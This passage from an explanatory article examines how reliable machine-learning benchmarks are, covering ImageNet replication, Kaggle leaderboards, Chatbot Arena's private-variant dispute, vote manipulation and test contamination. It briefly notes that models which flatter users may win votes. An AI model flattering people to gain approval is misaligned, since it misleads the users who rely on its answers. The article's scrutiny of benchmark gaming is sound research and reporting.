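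This was puzzling because the main set was supposed to be as clear as the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to noise in the workers' votes. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and seem rigged. Flickr's unfiltered photographs probably included many more unclear pictures than ImageNet did, so a Flickr picture that eight out of ten workers selected was more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same share of votes to be an unclear one that had received extra votes by chance.

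Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of images to new workers, with 40 judging each image. On average, the workers said an image matched its label 85.2% of the time for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise, the researchers could explain all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy. The remainder could come from overfitting or from other differences between the photographs, so overfitting probably caused only a small part of the fall.

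Researchers who built a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, found no overfitting, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching the captions of web images instead of having people choose pictures by eye. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the recreated version. Shirali and Hardt argue that choosing by eye had filled ImageNet with stereotypical, overly simple pictures of each class.

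But repeating a benchmark's procedure can't show whether models have learned the quirks of that procedure. ImageNet gives each image one label, although *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models on the original images with improved labels. Gains under the old labels tracked gains under the new ones closely for the less accurate half of the models but more loosely for the rest. Several models in the more accurate half matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. A higher ImageNet score had therefore become less informative among the more accurate models, even though Recht and colleagues had found no diminishing returns.

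### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner test because they split their test data into a public set and a private set, usually at random, so the two shouldn't differ in difficulty. Competitors submit predictions for every test example without knowing which set it belongs to. During the competition they see only their public score. Their private score, which Kaggle reveals at the end, decides the winner. If competitors overfit to the public set, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

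Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 competitions that used ordinary accuracy, the average gap was within about two points, and public scores were too low about as often as too high. The other 86 competitions used different measures and gave a similar picture, but the researchers couldn't calculate margins of error for them from Kaggle's data.

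The most popular of the accuracy competitions, on predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions scored on 249,344 public examples, and the two scores stayed very close. A single attacker who submitted random answers that many times to a yes-or-no test of that size could have gained about 12 points by using a majority vote.

The five exceptions had unusual test data. In one, on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers confirmed that the split wasn't properly random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting. That is reasonable, but theory predicts the most overfitting on small tests, so their reassuring result applies mainly to large tests. They suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples.

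They found more signs of overfitting among the top 10% of submissions. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, those submissions scored about one point higher on the public set than on the private one. In a speech-recognition competition, they scored about one point lower on the public set. Across the four largest accuracy competitions, gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but overfitting this small would rarely mislead anyone about how good a model is.

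Overfitting to a public leaderboard can change who wins a competition. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in simulated physics data. One team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. It finished first on that leaderboard but eighth on the private one, which determined the final ranking. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, uses the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions with large gaps between the two leaderboards, but they were selected for those gaps, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

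A re-test of a text-search leaderboard is harder to interpret. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top entry on the public leaderboard ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, when re-tested on private queries. The private ranking was much less certain because it used only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 for the public one.

The Kaggle results also help to explain the drop in ImageNet scores. When the new data came from the same source as the old, absolute scores held up as well as rankings did. The ImageNet drop therefore seems to have come much more from a modest change in the data than from heavy use of the test set.

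### The same designs on different data

Recht and colleagues scored models that had already been trained on ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the designs behind those models would also have won on another benchmark. They made a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it. They chose 1,000 nouns that don't overlap with ImageNet's classes and found 1,000 web images for each by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong. A neural network could tell which of the two datasets a picture came from 97% of the time.

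Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs from scratch on ImageNot, including AlexNet, ResNet and the more recent Vision Transformer. All nine ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. If the order had been random, the chance of this would have been one in 362,880. Accuracy ranged from 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best design on ImageNet, and from about 40% to about 60% on ImageNot, so the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

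Experimenters who know how the models are expected to rank could keep adjusting one until it reaches its expected place. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt set the tuning rules beforehand. They started each design with its usual ImageNet settings, gave each the same tuning budget, and widened the search only if some model failed to train at all.

This is good evidence that a decade of competition on ImageNet produced methods that work elsewhere, but it covers only the large steps. The nine designs were among the most influential of their time, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become influential, so the experiment doesn't show what share of all record-setting methods would transfer. It also provides little evidence about designs with nearly equal scores, because when the researchers trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the margins of error overlapped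 for most of the best ones.

### Why there was so little overfitting

One explanation is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. By the usual formula for correlated errors, this much agreement reduces the gain from choosing the best model by more than a third.

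Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still trust the scores. If researchers choose the models in advance and each is 75.6% accurate, they can test about 257,000 and still be 95% sure that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity between the models raises that number about fourfold. If researchers choose models after seeing earlier scores, the guarantee needs a stronger assumption, because it has to cover every model they might have submitted had those scores been different. Measurements of the models that people actually built can't confirm that assumption.

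ImageNet's 1,000 classes probably also helped protect it from overfitting. Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later worked out how much is possible in theory. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten, and 40 of the Kaggle competitions used a measure normally applied to yes-or-no predictions.

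The third explanation is that developers rarely behave like attackers. Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything like their attack on ImageNet by accident. Researchers usually drop a change that doesn't help and build on one that clearly does. Recht and colleagues note that this resembles the Ladder, the method Blum and Hardt designed to limit what competitors learn from their scores. Recht and colleagues also point out that most researchers train networks on the same data with similar methods, which leaves fewer ways to fit the test.

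The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Researchers have measured how similar models are and have tested the effect of many classes, but they have mostly inferred developers' behavior from the absence of overfitting. Studying that behavior directly would require records of failed attempts and of how each score influenced the next attempt. The team that fell from first to eighth in the Higgs competition tuned to its public score, which fits the explanation but is only one case. Mania and colleagues think the full answer combines several causes.

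### When a benchmark combines many tasks

The models in these image re-tests had known training data, and each performed a single task. For language models, outsiders seldom know the training data, and leaderboards often combine many tasks into one ranking.

Combining tasks can make a ranking unstable even if nobody games it. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by how often they beat each other across five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads by three wins to two. Someone then adds a weak model, C, which loses to B on all five tasks but beats A on the two that A lost to B. A gains three wins and B gains five, so B now leads by seven wins to six, although neither A nor B has changed.

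*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) connects this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections that also applies to rankings of models. The theorem covers rules that produce an overall ranking using only the ranking on each task, accept any combination of those rankings, and put one model above another whenever every task does. Under such a rule, adding or removing a third model must sometimes change the order of two others, unless a single task determines the overall ranking.

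Averaging scores avoids this, because a model's average doesn't depend on which other models are included. But an average gives more influence to tasks where scores differ widely. Random errors in a task's answer key narrow the gaps between models without changing their order, so that task counts for less and the overall ranking can change.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes of both kinds. On the Open LLM leaderboard, which averages six varied tasks, they could move one of the top 100 models by about 45 places while leaving at least half of each task's answers unchanged. They also divided ImageNet into 20 artificial tasks, but such changes hardly moved its ranking because those tasks rank models similarly. Across the seven averaged benchmarks they studied, rankings tended to be less stable when the tasks ranked models more differently.

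They also studied 11 rankings based on wins. In more than half, adding a carefully chosen set of weaker models could move one of the leaders by at least half the length of the list of leaders. This can be a small move. Seven of the 11 rankings came from an image-generation benchmark with 26 models, where the leaders were the top fifth, or about five models, so half the list was only two places.

These were worst cases, but ordinary choices about which benchmarks and models to include, and how to weight the benchmarks, can also change rankings. *BenchScope* (2026) found that dropping MMLU-Pro from a suite of six language-model benchmarks moved the leader to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. It also found that giving the six benchmarks random weights changed the winner in 38% of trials. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that adding Llama-2, an older language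 model, changed the order near the top of another leaderboard, but argues that sound rankings across several criteria are still possible.

Varied tasks also help, because a model may do well on one benchmark for reasons that don't carry over to others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how reliably AI agents could be ranked with a fixed number of test tasks. Spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. A varied benchmark can therefore be a better guide to which models are generally strong, even if the top-ranked model depends on how the organisers combine the scores.

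## Private variants and selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise. Its visitors write the questions and judge the answers, so the test changes every day. LMSYS, a research organisation, ran the site in its early years. The site later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena, which had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

A developer can rise on a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena without building a better model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a few large developers test many private versions of their models and publish only the best score. Arena rejected most of the accusations. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Arena was defending its own leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

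### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, which the site picks and labels Model A and Model B. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't vote based on a model's reputation.

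A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a score s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)).

On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has odds of about ten to one of winning a vote between them, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. Arena's software computes the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

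The formula can compare two models that were never matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. That prediction can be wrong if, for example, A's lead comes from coding questions and C is better at Russian.

### Twenty-seven variants from Meta

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's published data leaves out private models, so the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. None of the private models seemed to come from a university. These counts are approximate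 because models are sometimes wrong about who made them.

The researchers say they learned of the practice in November 2024, when they asked Arena why a Cohere model was appearing less often than its rivals. They concluded that Arena had an unstated policy favouring a few developers. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for developers such as OpenAI or xAI.

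Neither side disputes that private testing took place or that developers could withhold the scores, but they disagree about whether every developer had a fair chance to test privately. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier wording was unclear on this point.

### What the best variant gains

Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage by simulating a developer whose variants have an average score of 1200. Publishing the best of 20 variants raised the score by about 50 points, although the paper's summary box still gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the original simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve, and that the researchers' choice of its width determined the result. The paper now describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley-Terry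 model, but the result still depends on how much the variants differ in real strength.

Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, whose scores could differ only by chance. The best of 50 variants, each with 3,000 votes, gained about 11 points. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 independent scores would be about 14 points too high. The best of 27 would be about 13 points too high, or 22 if each variant had only 1,000 votes.

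The two simulations measure different things. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and the rest would come from choosing a variant that voters preferred. Arena considers making that choice "part of a benchmark's job". Singh and colleagues reply with a simulated case in which a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants. On these numbers, most of the advantage reflects voters' real preferences, but the ranking doesn't compare developers on equal terms.

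Arena also argues, correctly, that luck disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant has 3,000 votes from private testing and collects 3,000 more after release, the error in its score due to luck halves on average. However, more votes don't remove the advantage a provider gets from having more variants to choose from.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals, the ranges in which the true scores probably lie, overlap. A gap of 17 points is about what chance would produce. But a developer who can withhold the lower score benefits from this random variation. With scores this uncertain, publishing the better of two identical entries gains about 6 points on average.

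The researchers then submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. If the reported ranges are the usual 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably preferred the higher-scoring version, a difference that was not clear from Cohere's own tests.

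### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives a developer more of the visitors' prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for models from Reka, a smaller company. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often have several of them.

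The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, and open-source models about 9%. Arena objected to the last figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because the 9% covers only fully open-source models. The researchers estimate that another 29.7% went to models such as Llama, whose developers publish the weights but not everything used to produce them, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%.

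Extra prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then compared each with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge:

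| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. Arena objected that an AI judge scoring a fixed set of prompts can't show what human voters would do on the live site. Singh and colleagues defend using ArenaHard as a substitute by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's own ranking. Agreement may be weaker among newer models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings by AI judges with Arena's human ranking, using a dozen different models as the fixed opponent. It found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.43 to 0.54, meaning the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly three pairs of models in four.

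The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but the 112% figure doesn't estimate how much a developer would gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks. But MMLU is a narrow check, because a model could become much better at helping people in conversation without learning more facts for a multiple-choice exam.

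### Models that disappear

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and about 88% of the open ones. Arena did not dispute the count in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly.

Retiring a model can distort the scores of those that remain, because visitors' questions change over time. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D retired before the second task became common, B's score still included its early wins over D but few of the losses that would have followed, so B finished higher than it would have if D had stayed.

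In July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to battles between models that rarely appear, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This corrects for unequal numbers of battles and widens the confidence intervals, so more models tie. The reweighting can't supply votes on new questions for models that have been removed. Nobody has published an estimate of how much removals changed the actual ranking, and Singh and colleagues' evidence on this comes from a simulation.

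### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his website, Meta advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That score put this version in second place. Meta released a different version to the public, which Arena tested separately. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

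Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed reports of uneven quality on how various services were running the new models. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

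Picking the luckiest of 27 variants would add about 13 points, which is probably too little to explain a difference of 30 places. The customisation mattered more. The released version's low rank also exaggerates its weakness, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks, places the model 15th of 101 at its release.

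### What voters reward

Arena's own researchers had already found that voters favored some answers partly for their presentation. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. The ranking changed when they adjusted for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, bold type and lists.

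Their method, style control, adds terms for these features to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but A always writes more and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The ordinary formula gives A a lead of 70 points. Style control uses all the battles on the site to estimate how many points the extra length adds, then subtracts them from A's lead, which leaves the two models equal.

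Style control adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. It moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth, so length and formatting may explain only part of the model's success. Tone could explain some of the rest. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the formula and found that a positive tone tends to win votes. Models that flatter their users may benefit from this, but measuring tone can't separate praise for the user from ordinary friendliness.

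A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and Arena acknowledges that positive answers may also tend to be better, so none of this proves that voters are being fooled. *Style Over Substance* (2025) provides more direct evidence that presentation can outweigh accuracy. In its experiments, judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A high rank on Arena is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are true.

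### Whether chasing votes led to new methods

Arena regards optimising for votes as a form of progress. Its operators said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if private testing helps developers give millions of people what they prefer, "that's a positive thing". This is partly reasonable, since people who use a chatbot every day may well be better off with clearer and friendlier answers.

It is harder to find a training method that a developer discovered while competing for votes and that proved useful elsewhere. The leaderboard's most visible products came from people trying to measure models or use the votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes the company's rival leaderboard, which also adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. In February 2026 Arena released Max, a program that uses more than 5 million votes to send each prompt to the model most likely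 to answer it well.

The Maverick episode suggests one reason gaming Chatbot Arena may not lead to research progress. Meta released a different model from the one that had won the votes, so other teams could read the winning answers but could not examine the model or build on it. This made the winning model harder to copy, and defenders of benchmarks argue that competition speeds up research through such copying.

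### Arena's rules and a new audit in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, met one of them in full:

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Arena gives the results privately to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several; no stated limit except capacity |
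| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Favour battles that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, because the earlier score may partly reflect luck. To guard against a repeat of the Maverick episode, Arena requires developers who want a score listed shortly before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. It removes the model if they turn out to differ.

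*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, examined a different weakness. It used more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models to test how far a dishonest developer could push a model up the ranking. A vote can help a model that isn't in the battle. If A is just behind B, a vote for a third model over B lowers B's score and may put A ahead. Adding up to 10,000 such votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and a rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000.

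To cast these votes, a cheater has to know which models are answering. Fleisig and colleagues could identify models with published weights more than 80% of the time by checking which one was most likely to have written a given answer. They also added ten copies of a well-chosen competitor, which raised models by up to 15 places. When they combined these methods with prompts in a language that suits the favoured model, they raised it by up to 45 places.

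These experiments used recorded votes and don't show that anyone has done this on the live site. Arena discards votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. It also has far more votes now, so supplying the same share of them would be much harder.

Fleisig and colleagues did not investigate private testing, and they say the extent of Singh and colleagues' concerns is debated. Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard using the data it releases, but the released data that Singh and colleagues examined left out private battles. Unless Arena now includes them, an outsider can recalculate the published scores but can't tell how many variants a developer tested and withheld.

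## Training toward the test and whether rankings survive it

Unlike Chatbot Arena, most benchmarks use the same questions for every model for years, so developers have time to prepare for them. Some preparation makes a model better at a whole kind of task, and some helps only with the particular questions on the test. Either can change the ranking by raising one model's score more than another's.

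### Why contamination counts as cheating and practice usually doesn't

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that researchers "can all agree" that contamination, meaning test data in the training set, should be avoided. Researchers are divided on training on the test task, which amounts to practising on material similar to the test.

A model that has memorised an answer gets one more question right but may have learned nothing it can use elsewhere, while practising on thousands of similar questions may also help it answer new ones, which is the purpose of training. Some practice is also necessary, because language models first learn to continue text, and developers have to teach them to answer questions before they are much use.

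Practice can still make a score misleading. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that has seen only three school mathematics problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. If both get it right, the second model's answer is weaker evidence that it can reason.

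Some training material falls between practice and contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and found material that works much like extra samples from major reasoning benchmarks. Training on such material may help only with questions typical of the benchmark. Developers can also look for related material on purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million documents by how similar they are to benchmark questions, then trains a program to pick similar documents from a much larger collection. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so the method mostly finds related material rather than copies of the test.

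### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or prevent training on the test task, so they propose giving every model the same training on the task before scoring it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere came to use it.

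The researchers tried this on their 56 models, which had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so they first separated the effect of computing power from the effect of a model's age with the formula

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

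The researchers then trained every model on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead almost disappeared, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from this training, and some that had scored at chance level rose by more than ten points.

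To check that practice alone could create such a lead, the researchers compared older models with copies of themselves that had received extra practice. The practised copies pulled ahead by about as much as the newer models had, and further training for both groups closed the gap again:

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
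| Practised copies over unpractised ones | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This is strong evidence that most of the newer models' lead came from practice. AI could still have progressed after 2023, because the comparison holds training computation fixed and developers were using more of it. Some newer models were also much cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times its size that had used a similar amount of training computation.

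Researchers had noticed that models seem to acquire some abilities suddenly once they reach a certain size. On MMLU, older models began to do better than guessing at around 10²² operations of training computation. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much, and their accuracy rose more smoothly with computation. Part of the apparent jump therefore came from how little the models had been trained on the format.

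Whether to use the adjusted score depends on the decision. It suits a company that plans to train a model further on its own data, because the company should care how good the model will be afterwards. Someone who uses a model as it comes benefits from whatever practice the developer gave it, so the ordinary score may be more relevant. Equal practice can also hide a real achievement. If a developer found an unusually good way to teach arithmetic, training its rivals on hundreds of thousands of arithmetic problems might bring them up to the same level.

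### How equal practice can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models take a multiple-choice test. Model A knows the answers to 60% of the questions and has practised the format so much that it picks the right option for 95% of those. Model B knows the answers to 70% but has had little practice, so it picks the right option for only 75% of those. Ignoring lucky guesses, equal practice has this effect:

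| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it knows the answer to | 60% | 70% |
| Share of those it gets right before practice | 95% | 75% |
| Score before practice | 57% | 52.5% |
| Share of those it gets right after practice | 95% | 95% |
| Score after practice | 57% | 66.5% |

Model A leads by 4.5 points at first but trails by 9.5 after both models have had the same practice at taking the test. Neither model has learned any new facts. Model A already had the skills needed to take the test, so more practice did not change its score.

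In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison of model families, Qwen 1.5, whose training data included instructions and answers, was well ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia before the adjustment. Afterwards, all three performed about equally for the same amount of computation, rather than changing places.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives evidence that equal practice can also change the order of models. In its method, each model sees one solved example and then practises on the benchmark's own questions. Before practice, models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Afterwards the two rankings largely agreed, so the order on at least one of them must have changed. One would expect this agreement if both tests measured mathematical ability with less interference from earlier practice, but it doesn't prove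 that the new ranking is right.

### Models that recite the test

Few developers publish their training data, so Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for signs of contamination in models' output. They gave four published base models (models not yet tuned as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original, "examble".

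The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, any answer options and the official answer, apart from differences in spacing and capital letters. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the coding test HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. A low figure doesn't prove that a model never saw the questions, because it may have seen them without reciting them word for word.

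Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Model | Original average | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's results are clearly contaminated, but its fall from first place to last doesn't prove that it is the weakest of the four. The rule is too harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any question it had memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100% to 3.7%, even though it had solved all six of the problems it didn't recite. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it got about 86% of the unrecited questions right, compared with 91% overall. ERNIE may have seen those questions too, so the 86% could also be inflated,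 and the effect of contamination on the ranking remains unclear.

Contamination can also mislead researchers about a training method. Some had reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when the training feedback was random or wrong. A later study, described by The Decoder, found that Qwen2.5 had memorised parts of popular mathematics benchmarks. On newly made problems, only correct feedback reliably improved the models. The reported gains had depended largely on the choice of benchmark, and other teams could have wasted time trying to build on them.

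Further training may weaken a model's memory of a test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on data that included questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding fresh data reduced the effect of the leaked questions. Fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems sometimes lowered the test score because it overwrote what the model had memorised. A lower score after more training can therefore mean that the effect of contamination has faded, although the largest model in the study had only 344 million parameters.

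### How GPQA questions entered a training set

A contamination case disclosed in July 2026 began as training on the test task. A German consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English, along with much of its training data. People who examined the data found rephrased questions from GPQA, a science test written by experts, including some from its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. The developers' paper, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), confirms this and explains how it happened.

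The developers had meant to include rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, as other developers also do. Their software selected the part of each benchmark labeled "train". GPQA has no practice questions, but its publishers had released the whole test under that label, so the software selected the test questions, which the developers rephrased in English and translated into German. Three other benchmarks had the same problem, but the developers had not reported scores on them.

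The developers had watched the model's scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the later part of training. Over the same period, its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points and its score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 9.0. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the 11-point gain on GPQA Diamond came from contamination. Finding out would require training the model again without the leaked questions.

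Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated every model's average without them. They report that this didn't affect the other rankings. They also corrected the dataset and now use a hand-made list, instead of labels, to check which part of each benchmark is safe to use.

Their other new safeguard searches the training data for sequences of words that also appear in the tests. It will catch copied questions but can easily miss rephrased or translated ones, the kinds that caused the problem in this case. Arena had already found rephrased test questions in widely used training sets, including one that a GPT model had generated. It also found that a standard search for text with a similar meaning did poorly on translated questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251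 test items by exact wording, near-duplicates and meaning.

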